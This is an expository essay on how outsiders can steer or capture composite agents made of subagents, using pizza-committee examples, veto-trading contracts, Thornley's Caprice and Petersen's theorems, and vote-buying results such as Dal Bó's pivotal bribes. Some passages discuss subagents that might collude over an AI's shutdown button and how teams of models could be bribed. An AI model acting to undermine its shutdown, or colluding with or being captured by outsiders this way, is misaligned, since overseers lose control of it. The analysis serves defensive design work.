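An opponent can also block a better outcome with an offer that both members like. If the pair starts with cheese and the pizzeria offers anchovy, both accept. David will then veto pepperoni, because he would fall from 3 to 2, and the pair is stuck at a total of 4. If the pizzeria had offered pepperoni first, they would have reached 5. *Why Subagents?* calls such preferences path-dependent, because the agent's final choice depends on its earlier ones. An opponent who sets the order of the offers can therefore steer the committee towards a worse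 outcome without proposing anything harmful.

The vetoes protect the members from capture. Each swap leaves every member at least as well off as before, so no sequence of swaps can take anyone below their starting point. This holds only if the members judge each offer correctly, but they don't need to know anything about later offers.

If utility is transferable, David can pay John to accept the anchovy deal. David gains 2 from the swap and John loses 1, so any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. A payment from John to David in the same range gets them from anchovy to pepperoni. No payment would get them from pepperoni to anchovy, because total utility would fall. A committee that can always arrange these payments therefore ranks the options by total utility, and its preferences are complete.

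The totals are meaningful only if the two utilities share a unit, which the vetoes don't require. Members may also disagree about how much compensation is due. If John exaggerates his loss and asks for 2.5, David will refuse and the deal will fail, even though both could have gained. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* raises this kind of difficulty by citing the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a buyer and a seller with private valuations can't in general secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

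### Trading vetoes in advance

Members who can't pay each other may still be able to trade vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which John stops vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Each loses 1 from the swap he stops vetoing, but if both swaps happen, the pair goes from mushroom to pepperoni and each member is 1 better off. The contract also fills the gaps in their preferences, so together they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

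The contract may be unfair if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. If offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni are frequent and offers to swap mushroom for anchovy are rare, David gives up a lot of anchovy and gets little back. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a random draw, made when the members sign, that decides whether each waiver takes effect. The members set the probabilities so that they can expect to end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change on average is that they sometimes get pepperoni where they would have had mushroom.

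Suppose, for example, that the pair starts with cheese and receives three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni or sausage. The table shows how many of the 64 equally likely sequences of offers end in each topping. The last column averages over the random draw, in which John's waiver always takes effect and David's does with probability 2/3.

| Final topping | Both keep their vetoes | Both waivers always apply | Randomised contract |
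|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

The randomised contract moves three of the 64 sequences from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Each member's expected utility therefore rises by 3/64. If both waivers always applied, John would gain 7/64 and David only 1/64, and David would lose if he valued anchovy at more than 3.5. With randomisation, nobody needs to know how much David likes anchovy, since he gets it as often as before.

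One third of the time, David's waiver doesn't take effect. The pair then treats anchovy and pepperoni as tied and ranks both above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell also count this as maximising a utility function, because such a function can represent ties but not strong incompleteness. They conclude that a group with strongly incomplete preferences always has a reason to sign some contract of this type, and will keep signing them until it acts like a single utility maximiser.

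The argument is only that some contract beats having none, and a better one may exist. This was the reply to a reader who described a case in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* where offers of the second swap are three times as common as offers of the first. The right probabilities are then 1 for the first waiver and 1/3 for the second, so if one offer of each kind arrives, the group misses the full improvement two thirds of the time.

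Another commenter points out that the contract relies on further chances to trade. If John and David are on a desert island and a boat can rescue only one of them, neither will give up his veto over being the one left behind. The same presumably applies to a composite agent facing a single irreversible decision, such as a long supply agreement with no exit clause, because the member who loses can't expect a later offer to make up for it.

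### When the opponent controls the offers

Wentworth and Lorell warn that the contract "depends on the numbers" and assume that both members expect the same mix of offers. They discuss this in terms of how common each offer happens to be. This dependence becomes a weakness if an opponent chooses which offers arrive, though that is an inference, not their claim.

Suppose John and David have signed the contract, both waivers are in effect, and they start each evening with a mushroom pizza. If the pizzeria offers only anchovy, John has to allow the swap, so he loses 1 each evening while David gains 2. If they start with anchovy instead and the pizzeria offers only pepperoni, David loses 1 each evening and John gains 2. The contract was good for both of them under the mix of offers they expected, but the pizzeria can make either of them lose by choosing which offers to make.

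Neither strategy is capture, because the total rises by 1 each time, but both can still work as wedge offers. After ten evenings John is down 10 and has a good reason to leave the contract. If he leaves, he regains his veto, and the pizzeria can again block the pair by offering anchovy. If he can't leave but can influence other decisions, he may start using his remaining vetoes as leverage.

The same strategy does produce capture with different numbers. Suppose John values mushroom at 5, pepperoni at 6, sausage at 7 and anchovy still at 1. His order of preference is the same, so the vetoes are too. The randomised contract still gives him an expected gain of 3/64 under the expected offers, so he still has reason to sign. But each swap from mushroom to anchovy now lowers John's value by 4 and raises David's by only 2, so the pair loses 2 in total. Nothing in the contract prevents a swap that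 one member strongly opposes, because the contract doesn't take into account how strongly members feel.

Paying for each swap as it happens avoids the problem. With the original numbers, David could pay John 1.5 whenever they accept anchovy, leaving each of them 0.5 better off regardless of which offer comes next. With the changed numbers, David's gain of 2 can't cover John's loss of 4, so John vetoes the swap. An opponent gains nothing by controlling the mix of offers if every accepted offer benefits both members on its own.

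Members who cannot compensate each other could limit the imbalance instead. For example, John's waiver might lapse after three anchovy swaps with no pepperoni swap after them, which would cap his loss at 3 under the original numbers. But an opponent could deliberately use up the three swaps to restore his veto, so a low cap makes blocking easier even though it helps prevent capture.

### Thornley's objection and Wentworth's reply

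The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the case for signing these contracts assumes an unnecessarily short-sighted committee. He had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI systems willing to shut down. He hopes that an agent with no preference between outcomes where its shutdown button gets pressed and outcomes where it doesn't would have no reason to interfere with the button. If agents tend to fill in their missing preferences, that safeguard may disappear.

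In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley calls the committee's rule a myopic veto rule, because it compares each offer only with what the agent has now. He proposes an alternative he calls Caprice. An agent following Caprice compares the results of whole sequences of trades. It rules out a sequence if another available sequence does better on at least one utility function and no worse on any, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

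Suppose the pair has mushroom and knows that it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni. Keeping mushroom is worse for both members than ending with pepperoni, so Caprice rules it out. The pair therefore swaps to anchovy without needing a contract, and may or may not go on to swap to pepperoni. Caprice also requires the pair to remember what it has turned down. If it has swapped pepperoni for anchovy, it won't then swap anchovy for mushroom, because it could have kept pepperoni.

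Thornley also argues that an agent wouldn't be driven to complete its own preferences. If the agent can see the later trades, it can follow Caprice. If it can't, it doesn't know it has missed anything and has no reason to change. He accepts that a far-sighted designer might still complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent. This seems realistic for composite AI agents, since a firm can examine many past negotiations before deciding which vetoes to give its agent's members.

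Wentworth replied that looking ahead isn't enough, because the agent also has to know which trades will be available. When someone offers John and David anchovy for mushroom, they don't know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. He suspects that Caprice looks good mainly because philosophers test it on small decision trees, which implicitly give most possible trades a probability of zero.

Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. In the pizza example, let r be the probability that a pepperoni offer follows, and suppose the pair commits to accepting it. Swapping mushroom for anchovy then gives

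John: 3r + 1 × (1 − r) = 1 + 2r

David: 2r + 3 × (1 − r) = 3 − r

Mushroom gives John 2 and David 1. David gains from the swap whatever r is, and John at least breaks even if r is 0.5 or more. Caprice requires the pair to swap if r is above 0.5 and allows either answer if r is below 0.5.

Wentworth's point matters a lot when the other side chooses the offers. If the pizzeria persuades the pair that r is 0.6, John expects 2.2 from the swap and the pair has to take it. If the pizzeria then never offers pepperoni, John is left with 1. The myopic veto rule would have protected him because it ignores promises. An agent that plans ahead therefore needs to check whether later offers are binding. If the pizzeria commits in writing to supply pepperoni on request, Caprice lets the pair out of a trap they can't escape with vetoes alone.

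Another of Thornley's examples suggests that an agent may be safer if an opponent can't predict it. An agent can't rank A against B and will face one of two situations. In one, choosing B would later let it swap to A+, an improved version of A, so an agent that chooses A misses a sure gain. In the other, choosing A would later let it swap to B+, so an agent that chooses B misses one. A short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p. If the situations are equally likely, it misses the gain with probability

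0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

The value of p makes no difference, so committing to A or to B doesn't help. Thornley uses this to show that completing one's preferences isn't always an improvement. But if an opponent learns p before picking the situation, the probability of a miss becomes the larger of p and 1 − p, which is 1 for an agent that has committed either way and 0.5 for one that tosses a coin. Completing its preferences would then be the worst thing this agent could do if the opponent knows about it.

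### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved formal results for this side of the argument. He calls an agent unexploitable if nobody can use its preferences to force it into a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely allow it to. An invulnerable agent is both.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on Strong Maximality, a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Strong Maximality removes every option that the agent likes strictly less than another, then removes any option that the agent considers exactly as good as one already removed. It requires only that the preferences contain no loop with a strict preference in it. Petersen applies the rule to plans, then lets the agent pick any surviving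 plan that wasn't strictly worse than another surviving plan at an earlier point.

Under Bradley's rule, even an agent that doesn't look ahead is unexploitable if it knows what each option is. To be opportunistic as well, it has to plan, and Petersen proves separate results for different kinds of planner. A naive planner picks its favourite plan at each step and may change plans at the next. Under uncertainty, his guarantee for this planner requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated planner predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them. His guarantee for this planner doesn't need that condition.

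The difference between naive and sophisticated planners matters if an opponent can read or guess the agent's plans. Suppose the pizzeria offers pepperoni only to customers who intend to refuse it. The chance of an offer now depends on the plan, so the guarantee for naive planners doesn't apply. A sophisticated planner can see that if it plans to accept pepperoni, it will never be offered any, so swapping mushroom for anchovy would leave John with 1. Of Petersen's results, the one for sophisticated planners best fits an opponent who reacts to the agent.

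The guarantee still depends on what the agent believes. In the comments, Petersen describes it as the agent doing as well as possible given its knowledge and values, even if its model of the world is wrong. His theorems still hold if an opponent successfully lies to the agent about future offers.

He also asks whether repeated choices would gradually fill in the agent's missing preferences, which he calls trammelling. He argues this doesn't happen when the agent knows the possible choices in advance. A mule that can't rank hay against water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it was free to go either way. Some trammelling can occur when the agent meets choices it had never considered, if they bring new options. Suppose John and David swap pepperoni for anchovy and then get an unexpected offer of mushroom. They have to refuse because they have already given up pepperoni,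 even though they can't rank mushroom against anchovy.

Petersen proves that this effect has a limit if the options fall into groups, with every option comparable to the others in its group and to nothing outside it. The choice between the best options of the different groups always stays open. Without cheese and sausage, mushroom and pepperoni form one group and anchovy forms another. An opponent who surprises the pair can stop them from choosing mushroom but can't force a fixed preference between pepperoni and anchovy.

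Wentworth objected to this definition of trammelling. He argued that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the trammelling all happens immediately. Petersen answered that what counts is which plans the agent would have been willing to pick, because an agent with several acceptable plans has no reason to shift probability from one to another.

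An opponent who has to commit to a series of offers before the agent picks its plan faces the uncertainty Petersen describes, but one who learns the plan first can predict the agent's response to every offer, much as Wentworth says. A composite agent would therefore lose the benefit of having kept its options open if it wrote its plan into a log that suppliers can read.

Petersen also pointed out that his results concern a single agent with incomplete preferences and don't rely on subagents. He thought collusion between subagents looked like the main initial obstacle to building such an agent out of several parts. Wentworth had described two members, one that wants the shutdown button pressed and one that doesn't, that might agree to have the agent press it in some cases and protect it in others. Such a deal could arise without an outside opponent, but an outsider who can propose it to the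 members would make it more likely.

### The price of giving up the veto

An invulnerable agent can still be captured. Suppose John and David have pepperoni and the pizzeria offers to swap it for anchovy. John would lose 2 and David would gain 1, so the total would fall from 5 to 4. Under the myopic veto rule, John refuses. Caprice and Dynamic Strong Maximality permit either answer, because neither pizza is better for both members. If the pair decides by coin toss, the pizzeria succeeds half the time.

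The offer doesn't have to be generous to David. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* shows how a series of options that nothing beats can converge on an option that something does beat. In the purchasing agent's case, the incumbent supplier charges $100 with an expected loss of $10, and a rival offers $99.99 with an expected loss of $30. The price member gains a cent and the risk member loses $20. A rule that excludes only options worse for everyone allows the rival's offer, and would still allow it if the discount were a hundredth of a cent.

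One remedy is to let the agent's current position decide such cases. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* considers using the starting state as a tie-breaker, mainly to argue that it would cause problems for shutdown, but it looks more promising against wedge offers. The agent would keep what it has unless another available plan was at least as good for every member and better for at least one. It would refuse the rival's cent, and it would swap mushroom for anchovy when a binding offer of pepperoni followed. It would then need to continue to pepperoni, because stopping at anchovy would leave John worse off than when he started. If anchovy were the only offer, the pair would still turn it down and stay at 3 instead of 4, unless David could compensate John.

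## Buying a majority committee at almost no cost

A designer who finds that vetoes block too many good deals might let a majority decide instead, so that one member's objection no longer stops a worthwhile switch. An outsider who wants a harmful proposal accepted then needs several votes, but *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that the outsider can get them for almost nothing, even when every member opposes the proposal. The outsider mainly needs a way to pay more for a decisive vote than for other votes. This can work even if the members have identical interests, because the offers alone are enough to stop them acting together.

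### Three members and three pennies

Suppose three members vote simultaneously on a proposal that needs two yes votes to pass. If it passes, each member loses $10 regardless of how they voted. The outsider promises every member a penny for a yes vote, plus $10 if that vote is pivotal, meaning it changes the outcome given how the others vote. The table shows what one member gets.

| Yes votes from the other two | This member votes no | This member votes yes |
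|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 |
| One | 0 | −10 + 10 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Two | −10 | −10 + 0.01 = −9.99 |

In the first row the proposal fails either way, so voting yes earns a penny. In the second row the member's vote decides the result. Voting yes passes the proposal and costs the member $10, but the outsider pays the member $10.01, so the member still gains a penny. In the third row the proposal passes either way, and voting yes again earns a penny. Voting yes is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it beats voting no whatever the others do.

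All three members are in the same position, so all three vote yes. No vote is pivotal, because no member could have changed the result alone, so the outsider owes them only a penny each. It has kept every promise at a cost of $0.03, while the members have lost $29.97 between them. It would make the same offers even if the proposal were worth only a dollar to it. This kind of inefficient capture, in which the outsider gains less than the members lose, is the case to worry about.

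If a single person facing the same $10 loss made the decision, the outsider would have to pay them at least $10. But a committee member who refuses the offer may still lose $10, because the other two can pass the proposal anyway.

A larger committee isn't much safer. Dal Bó (2004), a draft of the same paper, extends the result to committees of any size and any voting threshold short of unanimity. With five members and majority rule, the outsider can make its offers to four members or to all five, and the vote is then 4–1 or 5–0. A large majority in favour is therefore no evidence that the members like a proposal.

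The draft suggests that pivotal bribes may help explain why some interest groups get political favours worth far more than they spend. It cites American data in which the average ratio of benefits to spending for certain groups was around 10,000. Other explanations are possible, and the ratio doesn't show that anyone used pivotal bribes.

### Talk doesn't help, but unanimity does

Suppose the members meet before the vote and all promise to vote no. Each of them can then vote yes and collect a penny without changing the result. If one does, a second member's yes vote becomes pivotal, but the outsider more than covers that member's loss. The third member can then no longer change the result, so they have reason to take a penny too.

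Dal Bó (2000), an earlier version of the paper, starts with an outsider who pays slightly over $10 for a pivotal yes vote and nothing for any other vote. A joint promise to vote no can hold under this offer, because a member who breaks it alone gains nothing. If the outsider also pays a penny for every yes vote, three yes votes become the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no member would do better by changing their own vote.

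Requiring a unanimous vote defeats the scheme because all three yes votes are then pivotal if the proposal passes. The outsider would owe each member $10.01, or $30.03 in total. It would pay that only if it gained more than the members lost, and each member would end up a penny ahead.

An outsider can use the same arithmetic to block a deal that every member likes. Suppose the deal needs all three votes and would gain each member $10. The outsider promises each member a penny for a no vote, plus $10 if that vote is pivotal. If both of the others vote yes, a member gets $10 by voting yes and $10.01 by voting no. If either of the others votes no, the deal fails anyway and a no vote earns a penny. All three therefore vote no, none of the votes is pivotal, and the outsider pays only three pennies. The outsider doesn't have to find a version of the deal that one member dislikes, as the opponent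 did in the earlier examples of blocking.

### Simpler offers cost about $20

Dal Bó next considers an outsider who can't pay extra for pivotal votes and can tie a payment only to the member's own vote. To make yes dominant for two members, the outsider has to offer each of them slightly more than $10, to cover the case in which that member's vote is decisive. The outsider owes this money whenever they vote yes, so the proposal costs about $20. The third member gets nothing and loses $10. An outsider who stands to gain $25 will still buy the decision, even though the members together lose $30 before payments.

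A smaller offer might work, but the outsider couldn't rely on it. If the outsider offers each of the three members $1 for a yes vote, three yes votes are an equilibrium, since no member can change the result alone. But one member voting yes for the dollar while the other two vote no is also an equilibrium.

The cost is also about $20 if the outsider can tie payments only to the final decision, as when the votes are secret. It promises two members slightly more than $10 each if the proposal passes. Those two can then safely vote yes, and the third again loses $10.

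The 2000 version proves that an outsider who sees only the number of yes votes, and not who cast them, can't get a three-member committee's approval for almost nothing. With five members, however, the outsider can promise one of them, B, a penny if there are no yes votes or exactly two, and promise the other four a penny each if there is exactly one. Somebody then has a reason to switch whenever there are two or fewer yes votes. For example, if nobody votes yes, anyone except B can earn a penny by doing so. The only equilibria without randomisation have four or five yes votes, and in these the outsider pays nothing. This scheme is much more fragile than pivotal bribes, because every member has to know all the offers, and it can fail if members choose their votes at random.

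### Members who dislike voting yes

Some members may mind how they vote as well as what the committee decides. A legislator might have a guilty conscience, or lose support at the next election. Let h be the personal cost of voting yes, on top of the $10 loss if the proposal passes. With pivotal bribes available, the outsider can choose between two methods. It can pay all three members h each and promise a further $10 for pivotal votes, which it won't have to pay. Or it can fully compensate two members, at 10 + h each. It picks the cheaper, so the cost is about

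min(3h, 2(10 + h))

If h is $2, capture costs about $6. The first method is cheaper until h reaches $20, where both methods cost $60. Even a small dislike of voting yes therefore makes capture cost something, but the cost can be well below the $30 the members lose from the proposal.

Members can create a similar cost for themselves by signing a contract before the outsider makes its offers. In Dal Bó's example, every member who votes no receives t/2 from each of the other two. Switching from no to yes always makes a member t worse off, so t has the same effect as h. If t is $15, the outsider has to spend about $45, and it gives up unless it would gain more than that. If it goes ahead, it pays each member about $15. The transfers between the members cancel out, so each is $5 better off after the $10 loss. If the members know how much the proposal is worth to the outsider, they can set t to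 take nearly all of its gain.

This protection requires money for the payments and a way to enforce them. Dal Bó suggests that political parties can help legislators enforce such deals. The designer of a composite agent could enforce transfers between its members directly, if the members value something they can transfer to each other.

### Secret and open voting

Secrecy prevents the outsider from paying for pivotal votes, but it also prevents anyone else from holding members responsible for their votes. Dal Bó compares the two effects in a committee whose members answer to constituents and each value keeping office at h. If the votes are open, the constituents replace only the members who voted for a bad proposal, but if the votes are secret, they see only that it passed and replace the whole committee.

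Under secret voting, a member therefore loses 10 + h if the proposal passes, and the outsider must fully compensate two members. Under open voting, the cost is the smaller of the two amounts above.

| Value of keeping office (h) | Cost under open voting | Cost under secret voting |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | almost nothing | $20 |
| $2 | $6 | $24 |
| $10 | $30 | $40 |
| $20 | $60 | $60 |
| $30 | $80 | $80 |

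In every row, buying the committee costs the outsider at least as much under secret voting as under open voting. But open voting lets constituents remove the members who took bribes and keep the others, so the committee becomes more honest over time. Once h is large enough, open voting also protects the committee as well as secrecy does. Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless the pressure on individual members is both strong and well informed. In a general election, voters answer to nobody for their choice, so their ballots should be secret. Legislators answer to voters, which is a reason for open votes, but constituents who misjudge proposals may reward members for bad votes. An outsider such as a government can also make pivotal offers to whole constituencies, for example by promising local projects, and the voters then won't punish a representative who helps bring the projects in.

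Dal Bó uses the same reasoning to explain why only some central banks kept their votes secret. When he wrote, votes were secret at the European Central Bank, where members might favour their own countries, but open at the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve, where he thought regional loyalties were less of a problem.

A composite agent may be able to get both kinds of protection, though this is an inference from the model. If the designer can see each vote and penalise a bad one by h, while the outsider sees only the final decision, a member whose yes vote doesn't change the decision loses h and earns nothing extra. No payment tied to the decision can then make voting yes dominant, so the outsider can't be sure of success however much they offer. This protection disappears if the outsider obtains the voting log.

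Published totals can also reveal individual votes. *B-Privacy* (2025) studies decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make decisions on a blockchain and usually give members votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. It finds that totals would reveal a significant fraction of individual choices even if the ballots were secret. Suppose an agent's three members have weights of 45, 35 and 20. Every combination of yes votes gives a different total, so an outsider who sees 65 knows that the first and third members voted yes. A composite agent with unequal weights should therefore keep its totals private as well as its votes.

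### The right to switch to unanimity

Members who can't sign contracts may still be able to change the voting rule. Dal Bó adds a stage in which the members hear the offers and then vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for the proposal. Otherwise, majority rule still applies.

The three-penny scheme no longer works, because each member does better by voting to switch away from majority rule. If they keep majority rule, the proposal passes and each loses almost $10. If they switch, the proposal can pass only if the outsider compensates all of them.

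The outsider can respond by giving a member a reason to oppose the switch. It can't see the votes on the rule, so it promises one member an extra $10 if all three vote yes on the proposal itself. It also makes the pivotal payments apply only under majority rule. The chosen member gains a penny if the committee keeps majority rule and the proposal passes, but gets nothing if the committee switches and the proposal fails, so that member votes against the switch. The number of members the outsider must pay this way depends on how many votes the switch needs.

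| Votes needed to switch | Members the outsider compensates | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three | One | $10 |
| Two | Two | $20 |
| One | Three | $30 |

In the first two rows, an outsider that gains $25 can buy a decision that costs the members $30. This inefficient capture disappears only when any single member can force a switch to unanimity. Any member the outsider doesn't compensate can then demand unanimity and vote no, so the outsider has to cover the full $30 and buys the decision only if it gains more than that.

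This right effectively gives every member a veto. Dal Bó warns that members with different interests could each demand unanimity for any proposal they dislike and then vote it down. The agent would then be as easy to block as any other committee with vetoes.

A less drastic rule can work if one member is trustworthy. Suppose one of five members never accepts bribes and always votes against harmful proposals. If a proposal needs four yes votes, the outsider has to buy all four of the other votes, so each is pivotal and the price rises to about $40. A good proposal can still pass over one member's objection. In a composite agent, the fifth member could be a fixed check that no outside offer can influence, if the designer can write one that recognises harmful proposals.

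### When members don't know each other's losses

Simple offers cost $20 if the outsider knows each member's loss and makes voting yes dominant for two of them. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) find a cheaper method for an outsider who must be certain of success but can pay only for individual yes votes. In their main example, each of three members privately learns their own loss, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The outsider then publicly offers some or all of them the same payment, b.

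Louis-Sidois and Musolff also assume that if there is more than one equilibrium, the members play the one most likely to reject the proposal. This favours the committee by ruling out outcomes in which everyone accepts a tiny payment because they expect everyone else to accept.

If the outsider pays only two members, the third votes no. Each of the two then decides the outcome whenever the other votes yes. To be certain of both votes, the outsider has to cover the largest possible loss for each, at a total cost of 2.

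Now suppose it pays all three, and each votes yes if their loss is below some cutoff v. A member is pivotal if exactly one of the other two votes yes, which has probability 2v(1 − v). For a member whose loss is exactly v, the payment has to equal the expected harm from voting yes:

b = v × 2v(1 − v) = 2v²(1 − v)

At a payment of 0.2, the members can use a cutoff of about 0.41, and the proposal passes only about 37% of the time. The right-hand side of the equation is largest at v = 2/3, where it is 8/27, or about 0.30. If the outsider pays slightly more than that, no cutoff satisfies the equation, and the only equilibrium left is for everyone to vote yes, whatever their loss. Capturing the committee therefore costs just over 3 × 8/27 = 8/9, less than half the cost of paying two members.

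Paying everyone saves the outsider money because each additional likely yes vote makes the other votes less likely to be decisive, and members accept less when they expect their votes to matter less. The members' combined loss averages 1.5, so a price of 8/9 still allows inefficient capture. Under other assumptions about the losses, the outsider may not pay every member, but it pays at least about one and a half times as many as it needs, or the whole committee if that is fewer. The more widely the possible losses are spread, the more members it pays. For some distributions, unequal payments are cheaper.

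Enlarging the committee from three members to nine, while keeping the two-thirds requirement, raises the cost of capture to about 1.64. That is less than twice the cost for three members, even though the outsider now needs six votes. Requiring unanimity protects better against capture, because every vote is then decisive and the outsider has to compensate every member for the largest possible loss.

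Private offers also protect the committee in this model. The outsider wants members to believe that it has paid all three, but if they did, it could save money by paying only two. Members therefore don't believe it, and the price returns to 2. This fits Miklós-Thal and Shaffer's finding that some divide-and-conquer offers work only in public. Dal Bó's pivotal bribes work in private too, because a member with a dominant strategy doesn't need to know what the others were promised.

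When members vote in turn and can see the earlier votes, the price of buying a three-member committee rises from 8/9 to 1.5. In large committees, voting in turn usually lowers the price, because early voters take the money and leave later voters to stop the proposal.

### What an outsider needs from subagents

A pivotal bribe depends on how every member voted, so the outsider has to learn the votes. The members also have to believe that it would pay. With the original offers, it would owe $20.02 if exactly two members voted yes, even though it expects to pay three pennies. Dal Bó considers members who disbelieve any set of promises worth more than the outsider stands to gain. He finds the scheme still works if the outsider's gain exceeds the combined loss of some pair of members. The outsider makes the full offer to those two and promises the third only a penny. If the offers are public,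 the third member can see that the other two will vote yes and that refusing would achieve nothing. An outsider that looks rich can therefore buy the decision for less, whereas in ordinary bargaining looking rich tends to raise the price.

The outsider only needs an upper bound on the members' losses. If it knows that no member could lose more than $15, it can promise $15 for a pivotal vote, because it doesn't expect to have to pay. This could make a composite agent easier to attack, since a supplier may be able to guess each member's worst case without seeing how the agent scores offers.

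*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a scheme that Andrew Miller devised against a system that pays voters P for agreeing with the majority about a fact. To make a false answer win, the attacker promises anyone who votes for it slightly more than P if the true answer wins, and nothing if the false answer wins. If the others vote truthfully, a false vote earns slightly more than the usual P. If the others vote falsely, a false vote earns P and a true one earns nothing. Everyone therefore votes falsely, and the attacker pays nothing. A blockchain contract can make the promise credible by holding the attacker's money and guaranteeing the payment.

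These voters don't have to care about the answer. By inference, a team of models could have the same weakness if each member's reward depends on agreeing with the majority and an outsider can add to that reward. One defence Buterin discusses is to take large deposits from voters and make the minority forfeit more when a vote is close, so that the attacker has to promise more than the deposit. He also notes that Bitcoin mining has the same theoretical flaw and has survived, possibly because enough participants are altruistic. Such attacks may therefore be harder in practice than in theory.

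Vote buying in DAOs is already common. *B-Privacy* describes a market worth more than $250 million in one protocol, and *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) notes that programs can both make the payments and verify the votes. According to the same paper, bribery should need more coordination as voting power spreads among more holders. That fits ordinary payments for votes, but pivotal bribes could remove much of the protection that spreading voting power provides.

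Subagents also have to value something the outsider can give each of them separately. A seller can't pay the risk member, but it can add a warranty that only the risk member's score takes into account. Payments for yes votes on a losing proposal are harder to arrange, because if the proposal loses, there is no contract to put them in. Without those payments, a member who alone breaks a joint promise to vote no gains nothing, so talk among the members can help again. The seller could instead promise better terms in a later deal, if the members believe the promise.

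An agent could also refuse any offer whose terms depend on its members' individual votes. A seller could then offer only ordinary contract terms, which take effect if the agent accepts and so work like payments tied to the final decision. To be sure of winning a three-member committee, the seller would have to compensate two members in full, but it could still leave the third with the entire loss.

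## Better terms for some members than for others

An outsider who can't see how members vote can't tie payments to pivotal votes, but may still be able to make a discriminatory offer, which gives some members better terms than others. Economists have studied such offers mainly in markets and lawsuits, where one party deals with many buyers or plaintiffs. Their research isn't about AI, so the applications to composite agents below are inferences.

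### Paying six buyers out of ten

Suppose a seller supplies ten buyers, and a cheaper rival wants to enter the market. The rival needs at least five customers to cover its costs. If six buyers sign contracts not to buy from the rival, only four are left and it stays out. Each of the ten buyers then loses $10 from the higher price, while the seller earns an extra $7 per buyer. The buyers lose more than the seller gains because they buy less at the higher price, and nobody gains from the purchases they give up.

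Several Chicago School antitrust scholars thought such contracts were harmless because a buyer would want $10 to sign and the seller would earn only $7 from it, so a seller couldn't profit by using contracts merely to exclude a rival. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, replied that the seller doesn't need every buyer. If a market has 100 customers and a rival needs 15 of them, the seller only has to sign up 86.

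Their model gives every signer the same bonus, but the proof of their main result has the seller paying only as many buyers as it needs. The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston separated these two cases in a comment published in 2000. Let N be the number of buyers, N* the number of signatures that keep the rival out, π the seller's profit per buyer and x the compensation a signer requires. If the seller can choose whom to pay, and the buyers can coordinate, exclusion is profitable when

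N × π > N* × x

In the example, the seller earns 10 × $7 = $70 and pays the six signers 6 × $10 = $60 in compensation. The signers break even, the seller keeps $10, and the four unsigned buyers lose $40 in total. Coordination here means that any group of buyers can refuse together if that would make all of them better off. It doesn't protect the four unsigned buyers, because the six signers are fully compensated and gain nothing by refusing.

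The seller can't do this if it has to offer all ten buyers the same payment and they can coordinate. They would jointly refuse anything below $10, and at $10 they would all sign, which would cost the seller $100. But without coordination, even $1 each might work if every buyer expects the others to sign, as in the three-member committee.

Exclusion also fails if the seller needs every buyer's signature, for example because the rival could survive with a single customer. The seller would again have to pay $100 to earn $70. Compensating everyone always costs more than the seller can earn, because x is larger than π.

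The cost of excluding a rival from a composite agent depends on which decision requires unanimity. Suppose the ten buyers are members of one purchasing agent. If an exclusive contract needs all ten members' consent, the seller has to pay $100. If switching to the rival needs all ten, the seller can keep its $70 by paying one member $10 to object. A designer who wants to prevent exclusion should therefore require unanimity for promises that close off future options, but not for decisions to use those options.

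In a reply to Segal and Whinston, Rasmusen and colleagues (2000) thanked them for improving the analysis but noted that the facts of the three U.S. Supreme Court decisions most relevant to exclusive dealing violate the theory's assumptions, so those cases can't show whether this kind of exclusion happens. Rasmusen and colleagues also pointed out that firms often have legitimate reasons for exclusive contracts.

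Laboratory evidence is more direct. Landeo and Spier's (2009) experiment, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, recreated the situation with participants playing the seller and buyers. When the seller had to make equal offers, communication between the buyers made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When the buyers could communicate and the seller could discriminate, exclusion became more likely, and sellers used divide-and-conquer offers more often than when the buyers couldn't talk. In a working-paper version, they also report that secret offers weakened the seller's power to exclude profitably.

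Letting members talk to each other is therefore a weak defence while an outsider can still favour some of them. Letting the outsider's rival talk to them too may help. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) added a fourth participant as the potential entrant, and buyers coordinated better on letting it in when it could communicate with them.

### Approaching the buyers one at a time

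The seller may have to pay almost nothing if it approaches the buyers in turn and each can see what the earlier ones decided. If the first four of the ten refuse, the seller needs all six of the others, and it would pay them $60 to earn $70. The first buyer can work out in advance that refusing won't prevent exclusion, so it will sign for a penny. That leaves nine buyers and five signatures to get, and the second buyer is in the same position as the first. The seller gets its six signatures for six cents, and the ten buyers lose $100 in total.

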